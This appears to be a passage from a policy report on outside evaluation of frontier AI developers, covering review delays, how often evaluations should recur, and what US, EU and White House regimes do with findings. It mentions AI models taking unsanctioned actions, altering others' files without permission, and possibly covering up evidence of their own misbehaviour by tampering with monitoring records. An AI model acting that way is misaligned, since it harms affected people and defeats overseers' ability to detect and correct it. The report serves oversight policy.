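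### How long reviews have taken

Delay is the time from the evidence to the developer's report, plus the time from that report to the outside review. The table gives both times for METR's work on Anthropic. It also includes the four-company pilot, for which METR wrote the report itself.

| Work | Evidence up to | Report published | METR's findings published | Report to review | Evidence to findings |
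|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | Summer 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 28 October 2025 | Same day | Over a month |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Dated 11 February | 12 March | 29 days | About a month |
| February risk report, automated research | February 2026 | February | 8 May | About 10 weeks | 10 weeks or more |
| Frontier Risk Report | 16 March 2026 | – | 19 May | – | 64 days |
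| August risk report, misalignment | 15 July 2026 | 14 August | 20 October | 67 days | 97 days |
| August risk report, automated research | 15 July 2026 | 14 August | 5 November | 83 days | 113 days |

The August report was already a month out of date when Anthropic published it, and the outside reviews took at least another two months. Anthropic changed its practices in the meantime. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) described new measures on 31 August, seven weeks before Jurkovic and colleagues published their review of the misalignment section. Their criticism of Anthropic's argument was still useful, but readers could not assume that the safeguards described in that argument were still the current ones.

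Delay matters most for an early warning. On 5 November, METR wrote that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's warning threshold. If the next report covered the six months after 15 July, more than 60% of that period had passed before the public learned this. Anthropic may have known earlier from drafts and conversations, in which case it could have acted before publication. On the same day as the review, METR also published an assessment of the company's state in October, which partly solved the problem by giving readers more current information.

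Incident reviews have been no faster. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out 80 days later, alongside an independent report. A thorough investigation takes time, but the evaluator could publish a one-page interim finding within two weeks on whether people should keep using the model in the same way.

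The simplest way to shorten the delay is to give the evaluator a draft when the developer starts its final edits. Embedded evaluators can begin earlier. Anthropic gave METR's team employee-like access only in October, after the August report was out, so Anthropic's next risk report will be a better test of how quickly a review can follow.

### A worked calendar

Suppose a developer publishes a risk report every six months, and each report covers events up to a month before publication. Its contract with an embedded evaluator has the terms suggested above, except that the developer has 15 days to report incidents. Between two reports in 2027, the developer releases Model B, which is much more capable than Model A, and then Model C, which scores 6% higher than Model B.

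| Date | What happens | What the evaluator does | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Risk report on Model A, with evidence up to 15 December | Publishes its review the same day, having had the draft for a month | The last month is missing |
| 25 January | Model B is ready for staff | Tests it and its monitoring for 10 business days | No record of real use yet |
| 8 February | Staff start using Model B | Reads the monitoring logs | Rare misbehaviour may not have appeared |
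| 15 February | Developer prepares to release Model B | Tests misuse and safeguards for 20 business days | Late changes to the model |
| 15 March | Public release of Model B | Publishes its findings with their validity conditions | New attacks on the safeguards |
| 6 April | Model B alters another team's files without permission | Nothing, because nobody has noticed | 14 days without an alarm |
| 20 April | Staff discover the incident | Nothing, because the developer hasn't reported it | Up to 15 more days |
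| 5 May | Developer reports the incident | Suspends its finding on internal monitoring and investigates | Staff still use Model B without a valid finding |
| 24 May | Public release of Model C | Nothing, because 6% is below the threshold | No outside test, and the incident is unresolved |
| 4 June | Investigation ends | Publishes its findings on Model B | Nobody knows whether they apply to Model C |
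| 15 June | Evidence for the next report closes | Gets the draft, which covers Models B and C | Later events will wait for another report |
| 15 July | Next risk report | Publishes its review the same day | The last month is missing again |

The public finding comes 59 days after the incident, and the evaluator spends only 30 of those days investigating. Requiring the developer to report incidents within two days would cut the total by almost two weeks. Better monitoring could cut it by up to two more weeks.

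Neither of these two reasonable rules covers Model C, because its improvement is too small to require an evaluation and the incident involved a different model. While an incident is open, the contract should also apply the incident rule to any model trained in a similar way to the one involved. The evaluator would then check Model C before 24 May, or the developer would delay the model until the investigation ended.

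The calendar also allows unusually little time for review. If the evaluator had taken 67 days after publication, as happened with the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, its review of the January report would have appeared on 23 March. Model B would already have been on sale for eight days, but the review would have covered Model A.

A change goes unreported longest when it happens just after the evidence cutoff for a report. If the developer quietly exempts a customer from a filter on 16 June and this sets off no trigger, the change is too late for the July report. It would first appear in the report of 15 January 2028, 213 days later, even though the developer had published every report on time.

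## Why evaluations need a maximum interval, and how long it should be

Some changes, like the filter exemption at the end of that calendar, set off no trigger and come to light only because an evaluation is due. A maximum interval is the longest time allowed between evaluations, whether or not anything has visibly changed. Most rules for frontier AI now contain such a limit, but it often applies to a document the developer writes about itself rather than to an outsider's examination.

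### What changes when nothing seems to happen

People find better ways to use a model after its release. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of giving a model better tools for browsing files, editing code and running tests. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test built from real software faults, when it was given some relevant files and wrote a fix. With the new tools, it solved 12.5%. The tools came out about five months after the model, so an evaluator who used the older method on release day would have underestimated the score the model could soon reach by a factor of more than nine.

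*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys many such improvements and expresses each gain as the extra training compute that would have produced the same effect. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. The surveyed models are old, and developers now build many of these techniques into a model before release. Newer models may therefore have less left to gain, but evaluators still can't test a model with tools that don't exist yet.

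A rule that requires evaluation at release never covers a model that stays inside the company, as Anthropic's Model 2 did. Safeguards can also weaken without anyone deciding to weaken them. For example, someone might exempt a team for a week and forget to end the exemption, or a software update might cut off part of a monitor's data. In October 2026, METR raised the concern that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and argued that developers should treat the tools that record what agents do as critical to security. If an agent can alter those records, the developer's dashboard may look normal even though the monitoring has failed.

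Attackers also learn, and once someone finds and shares a way past a filter, that filter protects against fewer people. METR found new weaknesses in its exercises against internal monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a monitor that passes one exercise may well fail the next.

Better tests can change a finding even if the model, its tools and its attackers all stay the same. METR's main measure of capability is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated its estimates with a larger set of tasks. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. A finding from the old tests could therefore be too reassuring or too alarming, and a developer could also benefit from a repeat if the finding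 was too alarming.

Finally, the developer often judges its own triggers, and a date leaves it much less room for argument.

### How far capability can move in one interval

If a capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) over an interval of *T* months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate that METR's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The right-hand column of the table shows what would happen if progress became twice as fast.

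| Time since the evidence | Growth if *d* = 3.6 months | Growth if *d* = 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 6 months, plus 2 months to publish | 4.7 times | 22 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | about 100 times |

The best public models in METR's November results had a time horizon of up to 27 hours. At the current rate of growth, the best models six months later would have a time horizon of about 86 hours, or two working weeks. The two-month delay matters because readers rely on the old findings until the new ones appear. With a six-month interval and a delay of 113 days, as with METR's November review, the time horizon would grow to about 6.5 times its earlier length before readers got an update.

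These figures describe the best available models at each date, so much of the growth comes from new releases, each of which should trigger its own evaluation. The table therefore shows how outdated an evaluation could become if every trigger failed, or if the developer did not release its newest models.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If the November doubling time is equally stable, horizons would grow by a factor of about 2.9 to 3.6 in six months. Changing the tasks can have a larger effect. In METR's January update, the doubling time since 2024 fell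 from 109 to 89 days, which would raise the six-month growth factor from 3.2 to 4.1.

Growth in everyday usefulness may be slower. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and cautioned that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates derived from METR's horizons with data from inside two companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. A gap between benchmarks and real work affects the growth calculation if it is widening, but not if it is constant. If Naam is right, 3.2 times is too high for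 practical ability, and the case for very short intervals is weaker.

A longer task horizon also doesn't necessarily mean greater risk. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI system can act alone. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, and most have clear instructions and automatic scoring. A model's horizon could triple without the model becoming more useful to someone growing a virus, while a much smaller gain could remove the last obstacle to a cyberattack. A more capable model can also be less dangerous than its predecessor if its safeguards are better. The growth figure is best read as a rough measure of how outdated the old evidence is.

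### When progress speeds up

A fixed interval between evaluations gives less protection as AI progress accelerates. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI alone makes this progress about 1.7 times as fast. All of them now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slows down substantially. In August, even the one who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. A forecast that changes this much in three months would be a poor basis for a law, but the change is a good reason not to fix the interval in law for ten years.

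A regulator could instead choose the largest growth it will tolerate between evaluations, *g*, and derive the interval from it:

*T* = *d* × log₂(*g*)

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a limit of twofold growth gives an interval of 3.6 months, threefold gives 5.7 and fourfold gives 7.2. If the doubling time halves, so does the interval. The regulator would recalculate the interval once a year from published measurements.

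The weak point is measuring the doubling time, *d*. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most tasks in its original set took people eight hours or less. By May, METR was warning that estimates of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable even with the enlarged set. Harder tasks have helped since then, but evaluators may again run out of hard enough tasks. If nobody can measure *d*, the interval should stay at its last value or shorten, because a saturated test is not evidence that progress has slowed.

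### Frequent or thorough?

A simple model shows why evaluating as often as possible can be a mistake, even though growth alone would favour it. Suppose each evaluation costs *c*. Each year, λ dangerous changes happen at random times without setting off a trigger, and each causes an expected harm of *h* per year until someone detects it. An evaluation takes place every *T* years and detects any given change with probability *p*.

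On average, a change happens halfway through an interval, so the next evaluation comes *T*/2 later. Each time an evaluation misses the change, detection slips by another *T*, and the expected number of misses is 1/*p* − 1. The mean delay is therefore:

*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

The evaluations cost *c*/*T* a year, and the harm from undetected changes is λ*hT*(1/*p* − 1/2) a year. A longer interval reduces the cost of evaluations and increases the harm. The total is lowest when the two amounts are equal, which gives the best interval:

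*T* = √( *c* / (λ*h*(1/*p* − 1/2)) )

For example, suppose an evaluation costs $1 million and detects 90% of dangerous changes, and two such changes happen each year. Each change adds a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a $10 billion disaster, so *h* is $10 million. The best interval is then 3.4 months. If the expected harm were a tenth as large, the best interval would be almost 11 months.

The formula is useful even though nobody knows *h* to within a factor of ten, because the total cost changes slowly near the best interval. In the example, evaluating every six months instead of every 3.4 months raises the total by only about 16%, while waiting a year raises it by 89%. A regulator who is unsure can choose an interval in the middle of the plausible range without adding much to the total cost.

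The formula is more useful for comparing frequency with quality. A half-yearly evaluation that detects 90% of changes has a mean delay of 3.7 months. A quarterly evaluation that detects only 40% has a mean delay of six months. To match the half-yearly evaluation, the quarterly one would have to detect about 58%. So if a shorter interval makes evaluators rush, changes may go undetected for longer.

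The Gujarat audits show that audits can be frequent but unreliable. Auditors made three scheduled visits a year and still reported false readings, and a fourth visit on the same terms would have done little to help.

That case also violates the formula's assumption that each evaluation has a fresh chance of detecting what the last one missed. An evaluator who examines only customers' traffic will never discover that a filter is missing from contractors' work, however often they return. In the extreme case, a quarterly evaluation finds the 40% of changes it can detect after an average of 1.5 months and never finds the other 60%. Repeated evaluations should therefore differ. The evaluator could keep a core of identical tests for comparison, replace the rest each time, and sometimes let a second team choose the new ones.

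The formula also treats *h* as constant, but an undetected fault in a monitor does more harm as the models it watches become more capable. During rapid progress, the best interval is therefore somewhat shorter than the formula gives.

### How nuclear inspectors set their intervals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It estimates how long a country would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb (the conversion time). It uses this estimate to set a goal for how soon inspectors should detect the loss of roughly enough material for one bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium.

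| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in pure compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The intervals only roughly match the danger. A country could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts well within the one-month goal, so the goal is a compromise between that danger and what inspectors can manage. The agency also uses cameras and seals to record what happens between visits.

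To set an interval for AI in the same way, an evaluator would ask how quickly an undetected change could lead to a catastrophe. If a model can find and exploit software flaws, an attacker could use it within days. A model that helps with a biological weapon leaves more time, because the attacker still has to get materials and do laboratory work. A gradual decline in a company's safety decision-making may take a year or more to matter. A single interval would be too long for some of these risks and needlessly short for others.

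The comparison has limits. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and have decades of engineering knowledge about bombs, but nobody has measured a conversion time for AI. Where the conversion time is only a few days, no practical interval between evaluations is short enough. The developer then needs safeguards that work from the first day, and the evaluator must check that they do.

### What companies and laws require

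Anthropic's first safety framework, published in September 2023, had the clearest reasoning for a maximum interval. The company would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The October 2024 version replaced the three-month interval with testing after six months' worth of such improvements. Version 3.0, from February 2026, commits Anthropic to a risk report every three to six months. The two reports published since then came about six months apart.

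In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It dropped both figures when it revised the framework in February 2025. DeepMind now tests "regularly", may test more often if progress is fast, and uses alert levels meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. This approach is flexible, but outsiders cannot tell when a test is overdue.

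These schedules loosened while measured progress sped up. METR's first published trend, from March 2025, had a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, capability grows only about 1.3-fold in three months, while at the latest rate it grows 3.2-fold in six months. The longer intervals did bring broader assessments, since a risk report covers far more than a round of tests, but the original reason for the three-month limit still applies.

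| Text | What recurs | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, 2023 | Company's own tests | 3 months |
| Anthropic's framework, 2024 | Company's own assessment | 6 months' worth of improvements |
| Anthropic's framework, 2026 | Company's risk report | 6 months |
| DeepMind's framework, 2024 | Company's own tests | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| DeepMind's framework, since 2025 | Company's own tests | None stated |
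| EU Code of Practice | Updated report on each of a developer's most capable models | 6 months, with exceptions |
| Anthropic's proposal for legislation | Company's risk report | 6 months "to start" |
| | Outside evaluation | "Regularly" |
| Illinois act | Outside compliance audit | 1 year |
| | Company's summary of risk from internal use | 3 months, unless the state agrees otherwise |
| H.R. 9925 | Licensed evaluator's (IVO's) report | 6 months |
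| | Outside compliance audit | 1 year |
| | Company's summary of risk from internal use | 3 months, unless the Under Secretary agrees otherwise |

Under the EU Code, a developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and uses have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it on the market within a month, or if it counts as similarly safe to a model already shown to be safe. The exception for unchanged models removes much of the benefit of a fixed date, because the developer judges whether anything has changed. Developers also do the updates themselves, and the Code does not require an outsider to examine each one.

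Anthropic's proposal for legislation sets a six-month interval for the developer's reports but not for outside reviews of them. The developer must hire an outside evaluator to review its most recent report within six months of the law's enactment and "regularly" after that. A developer could hire one every 18 months and argue that this was regular, leaving two out of three reports without review. Requiring a review of every report would fix this. Anthropic also writes that reports may have to become more frequent if AI progress accelerates. METR's November estimate, though very uncertain, suggests that progress has already accelerated at Anthropic itself.

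Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois act, which requires an outsider to check compliance once a year and large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use. A year is a reasonable interval for checking whether a company follows its procedures, because procedures change slowly. But the quarterly summary covers the risk that changes fastest, and no outsider has to verify it before it goes to the state.

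The federal bill in the U.S. House of Representatives comes closest to setting a reasoned interval. The IVO decides how often to report, based on the nature, severity and evolution of the developer's risks, but must report at least every six months. The government can demand an extra assessment at any time. If an IVO decides that an earlier finding no longer holds, it must submit a supplemental report within seven days.

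The bill's six-month maximum has two weaknesses. An IVO that hopes to keep its contract may always choose the full six months, whatever the risk. The six months also run from one report to the next, with no limit on the age of the evidence. An IVO could submit a report on 1 July that covered events only up to March, then do the same six months later. Readers would at least notice, because the report must state the period it covers. A better rule would measure the interval from the end of one evidence period to the end of the next and set a separate deadline for publication.

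### Objections to a fixed date

Cost is a weak objection to repeated evaluations of a single large frontier developer, because even a substantial evaluation takes a small share of what the developer spends on AI. A second evaluation is also cheaper than the first if the evaluator already knows the company's systems and can concentrate on what changed. But concentrating on changes makes evaluators more likely to assume that everything else stayed the same, so they should start again from the beginning once every few rounds.

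The shortage of evaluators is more serious. METR's time horizon tests involve about 1,000 runs, which in theory take a day but in practice take at least one or two weeks, because equipment fails and people have to check whether the model cheated. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon, and said it could not promise complete coverage because its capacity was limited.

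METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic took about half a person-year for one question. If six developers each needed four studies of that size every six months, one for each of Anthropic's four risk areas, the work would occupy roughly 25 people full-time. Quarterly studies would need about 50. Brundage and colleagues counted a few hundred full-time staff in the whole field, so half-yearly studies look feasible, but quarterly ones would use up a large share of the field and probably most of its biologists. Money may be easier to find than people, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

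If there are too few evaluators, a regulator could give the shortest intervals to the developers with the most capable models and longer ones to the rest. This would be better than holding every developer to a deadline that evaluators can only meet by rushing.

Routine can also turn an evaluation into a formality. Brundage and colleagues list this, along with standards that lag behind the industry, among the most urgent dangers for frontier AI auditing. A developer that knows the questions can prepare good answers, and an evaluator on a tight schedule may copy last time's conclusions. Both lower *p* in the formula. A regulator can check for this by working with a few people at the developer to plant a harmless flaw, such as a false entry in a copy of the logs, and seeing whether the evaluator finds it. Even a handful of such trials would give the first real estimates of *p*.

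The best alternative to fixed dates is continuous monitoring. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding may become misleading within "days or weeks", which is shorter than any practical interval between evaluations. Software can detect within minutes that someone has switched off a filter, so waiting for a quarterly visit seems outdated.

But software detects only what someone has set it up to detect. It would not have flagged the design of Anthropic's staff survey, and it cannot detect that a whole category of risk is missing from a report. The developer also usually runs the software, and METR's warning about AI systems that cover up misbehaviour applies directly to such monitoring. Someone independent has to test the monitoring from time to time, so the schedule Brundage and colleagues propose includes both.

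Evaluators who work inside a company can monitor its AI continuously, but they also need deadlines for stating their conclusions. Without a deadline, they can always find a reason to gather more evidence first. Deadlines make them write down what they believe and let outsiders see whether their view has changed.

### Matching the interval to what changes

One reasonable schedule uses both the growth figures and the nuclear inspectors' question about speed. Its intervals are judgements, because nobody has the data to calculate them properly.

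| What the evaluator examines | How fast it can change or do harm | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, monitors and agents' permissions | Staff can alter them in minutes | Continuous automated checks; the evaluator tests those checks every 3 months |
| Cyber and automated research abilities of the best internal model | Software abilities double in months; an attack can follow in days | 3 months |
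| Resistance of safeguards to attack | New methods spread in days or weeks | 3 months |
| Biological capabilities | New models may help more, but laboratory work slows misuse | 6 months |
| The developer's overall risk | Depends on everything above | 6 months |
| Governance, security management and safety culture | Usually slow, except after a reorganisation | 1 year |

The quarterly tests should be short, with a fixed set and a few new ones, so that they do not weaken the thorough half-yearly assessment. If evaluators can do only one of the two well, it should be the half-yearly assessment. A year is too long to wait between evaluations of anything that depends on what the models can do.

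The evaluator should be free to shorten an interval, and should publish its reasons. Only a regulator should be able to lengthen one, after hearing from the evaluator. If the deadline passes without a new evaluation, the old findings should lapse automatically, so that the developer gains nothing by delaying.

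## What regulators do with the results

An evaluator's finding can lead to a fine or keep a model off the market, but only if it reaches someone with the power to act. Most American rules require only that the developer publish the finding. H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, would change that but is still a bill, and the White House accord is voluntary.

| Regime | Who receives an outside evaluator's findings | Deadline | Highest penalty | Who can stop a model because of its risk |
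|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | State emergency agency, attorney general and public, with redactions | 30 days | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | Nobody |
| California and New York | No required audit | – | $1 million; up to $3 million for repeats in New York | Nobody |
| H.R. 9925, compliance audit | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, federal and participating state attorneys general, public | 30 days | $1 million a day | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |
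| H.R. 9925, licensed evaluator (IVO) | Under Secretary at the same time as the developer; public with redactions | 30 days for the public copy | $1 million a day; $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | European Commission's AI Office | Around the time the model goes on the market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
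| White House accord | A committee of the developer's board | None | None | Nobody outside the company |

### Disclosure in three states

In Illinois, the auditor delivers the report to the developer, which decides what to redact. As Levi and colleagues explain, the developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as it safely can.

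No state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The developer must keep a full copy while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so the attorney general could probably obtain it in a lawsuit. But the attorney general needs grounds to sue, and the developer may have redacted the information that would provide them.

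Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and members of the public can't sue under it, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. A developer risks a penalty if it skips the audit, fails to publish a required document or doesn't report an incident. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the act's $500 million revenue threshold, and is trivial for the largest developers.

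The auditor checks only compliance, so a dangerous model counts against the developer only if selling it broke a rule, such as a promise in the safety framework.

Law firms disagree about when the duty to have a framework begins. Levi and colleagues date it from January 2028, but DLA Piper treats only the audit as delayed beyond January 2027. The first auditors will have a year of conduct to examine if DLA Piper is right, and almost none otherwise.

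In California and New York, developers publish frameworks and reports on new models, and send state officials their own risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. Neither state has an official channel for outside evaluators to submit their findings. California's law, which Illinois copied, protects an employee who reports that a company is ignoring such a finding, but New York's does not. Virginia's law only directs officials to study whether a system of independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be feasible.

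### From an IVO's report to an emergency order

Under the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer could not delay bad news by holding on to the report. The IVO would send it to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, which starts a 30-day sequence:

- By day 14, the developer tells the IVO what it has done, or plans to do, about the recommendations.
- Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
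- By day 30, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can read the full report and the supporting evidence on request. If either of them, or a participating state attorney general, thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review it. The Under Secretary, rather than the developer, would therefore judge disputes like the one over Anthropic's redactions. The text is less clear about compliance audits. Under one passage, officials receive a redacted report, but under another, the developer must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication.

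A developer could pay up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or misleading the government, but not for ignoring the IVO's recommendations. The developer has to describe how it intends to respond to them, but it seems it could lawfully say it will do nothing. The Under Secretary could close this gap, because the bill calls for regulations on when corrective action is mandatory.

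The IVO has a stronger reason to report problems. It loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This makes it riskier for the IVO to stay silent than to criticise the developer, whereas auditors usually have an incentive to go easy on a client they want to keep. The rule could also lead IVOs to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make it hard for officials to find the serious ones.

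If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, sale or internal use, with or without a referral. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding.

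The fine for breaking an order, $10 million a day, may be too small to deter a developer on its own. A developer that earns $20 billion a year from a model takes in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the fine and keep selling. The criminal penalty for wilful violations, up to 10 years in prison, would be much harder to accept.

The bill gives the government no explicit right to test a model directly. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, but another private evaluator might do that work. Commerce would still need capable staff. If the Secretary has published methods for judging imminent risk, the department must apply them in a written technical assessment before issuing a final order.

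Congress has made little visible progress on the bill. In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new provisions on AI containment (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

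### The European Commission's own evaluations

The European Commission's AI Office has an explicit right to evaluate models, which the American laws don't give any regulator. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models since August 2026. Developers that follow the Code of Practice send the office a report on each covered model and include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

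The Commission can demand more documents under Article 91 of the act. If these aren't enough to show whether the developer complied, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office conduct its own evaluation of the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this and request access to the model, including its source code. When a developer disputes an evaluator's finding, the office can therefore have experts it chooses repeat the test. It should check those experts for conflicts of interest, as a client would check a private evaluator.

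If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce it. Where necessary, it can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses either request can be fined. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 500 times the largest single penalty in Illinois.

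### The White House accord

Under the accord, an auditor's findings go to the developer's own board. Mascellino describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it too. An independent committee of the board receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

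The September text set no dates. On 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met the six signatories, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines they agreed:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls |
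| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

The companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so an auditor may begin with nothing definite to check. The auditor has no deadline for finishing. The auditor's job is also unclear. In September it was to assess whether internal controls work, but the December statement, quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to an auditor who will "monitor model safety". That could mean testing the models, which requires different skills from assessing controls.

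The reported terms don't cover who outside the company sees the findings, how much access the auditor gets, or what happens if the board rejects a finding. A board could apparently keep an alarming report secret without breaking the accord.

The task force has time to fill some of these gaps. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That period ends on 12 February 2027. One of its vice chairs is building a system for companies to warn the government of hacks and other problems. Its leaders have told companies they won't tolerate "inadequate corrective action", but discussed no new laws at their first meeting.

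Legislation seems unlikely to come from the White House soon. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that when the administration unveiled the accord, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord does allow that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

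### Three ways to link a finding to action

Anthropic proposes that a government agency review developers' reports and outside evaluations for four violations:

1. The developer did not complete and publish the required documents or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards active.

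A government could use none of these and rely on publicity, punish only the first three, or act on all four. For example, suppose an evaluator reports that a model poses a significant risk of helping someone make a biological weapon. The developer disagrees, arguing that the evaluator measured textbook knowledge and that a real attacker would still fail in the laboratory.

If regulators rely on publicity alone, the developer publishes both opinions and keeps selling the model. Customers, investors and insurers may react, and no official can misuse the process to shut down a company. Public criticism can also improve a developer's documents, as METR's reviews of Anthropic have shown. But publicity works especially badly in biology, because readers can't judge who is right without knowing which steps the model helped with, and nobody should publish that.

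Penalties for the first three violations make it more likely that a finding exists and that a competent person made it. To enforce them, officials need to check only the procedure, which is easier than judging virology. The penalties also discourage a developer from discrediting its evaluator, since calling the evaluator unqualified would mean admitting to the second violation. But in this example the developer hired a good evaluator, gave it enough access and published the report, so it has broken no rule and the model stays on sale.

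Only the fourth violation lets the agency act on the danger itself, even if the developer disagrees with the evaluator. The remedies Anthropic lists are fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. If the evaluator is wrong, however, people may lose a useful model for months. A developer would also have far more reason to seek a lenient evaluator. In addition, "significant" has no agreed meaning, so one evaluator might use the word for a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe and another for 1 in 10,000.

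Two evaluators may also disagree. Anthropic would require at least one evaluation but doesn't explain what the agency should do if the developer commissions a second, more favourable one. If any adverse finding is decisive, an overcautious evaluator can stop a model, but if a favourable report cancels an adverse one, the developer can keep hiring evaluators until one of them reports favourably.

Under H.R. 9925, the outcome could depend on the word "imminent". A biological attacker may need months of laboratory work, so a significant risk might not be imminent in the ordinary sense. But the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, that definition covers any material risk that exists today, even if the harm is a year away. A court would have to choose between the ordinary meaning, under which the power would rarely apply to biological risks,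 and the literal definition, under which it would apply to almost any serious finding.

The best response to the disputed finding is probably a quick second evaluation and a narrow restriction. The agency would choose another evaluator, give it the same access and have it repeat the decisive tests within 30 days. In the meantime, the developer would block detailed virology help for the general public but otherwise keep selling the model. H.R. 9925 allows orders limited to particular users or purposes. If the second evaluator agreed with the first, the agency could require better safeguards before lifting the restriction. This approach would cost the developer much less than a full suspension and limit the harm one mistaken evaluator could do.

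### Do private evaluators end up making public decisions?

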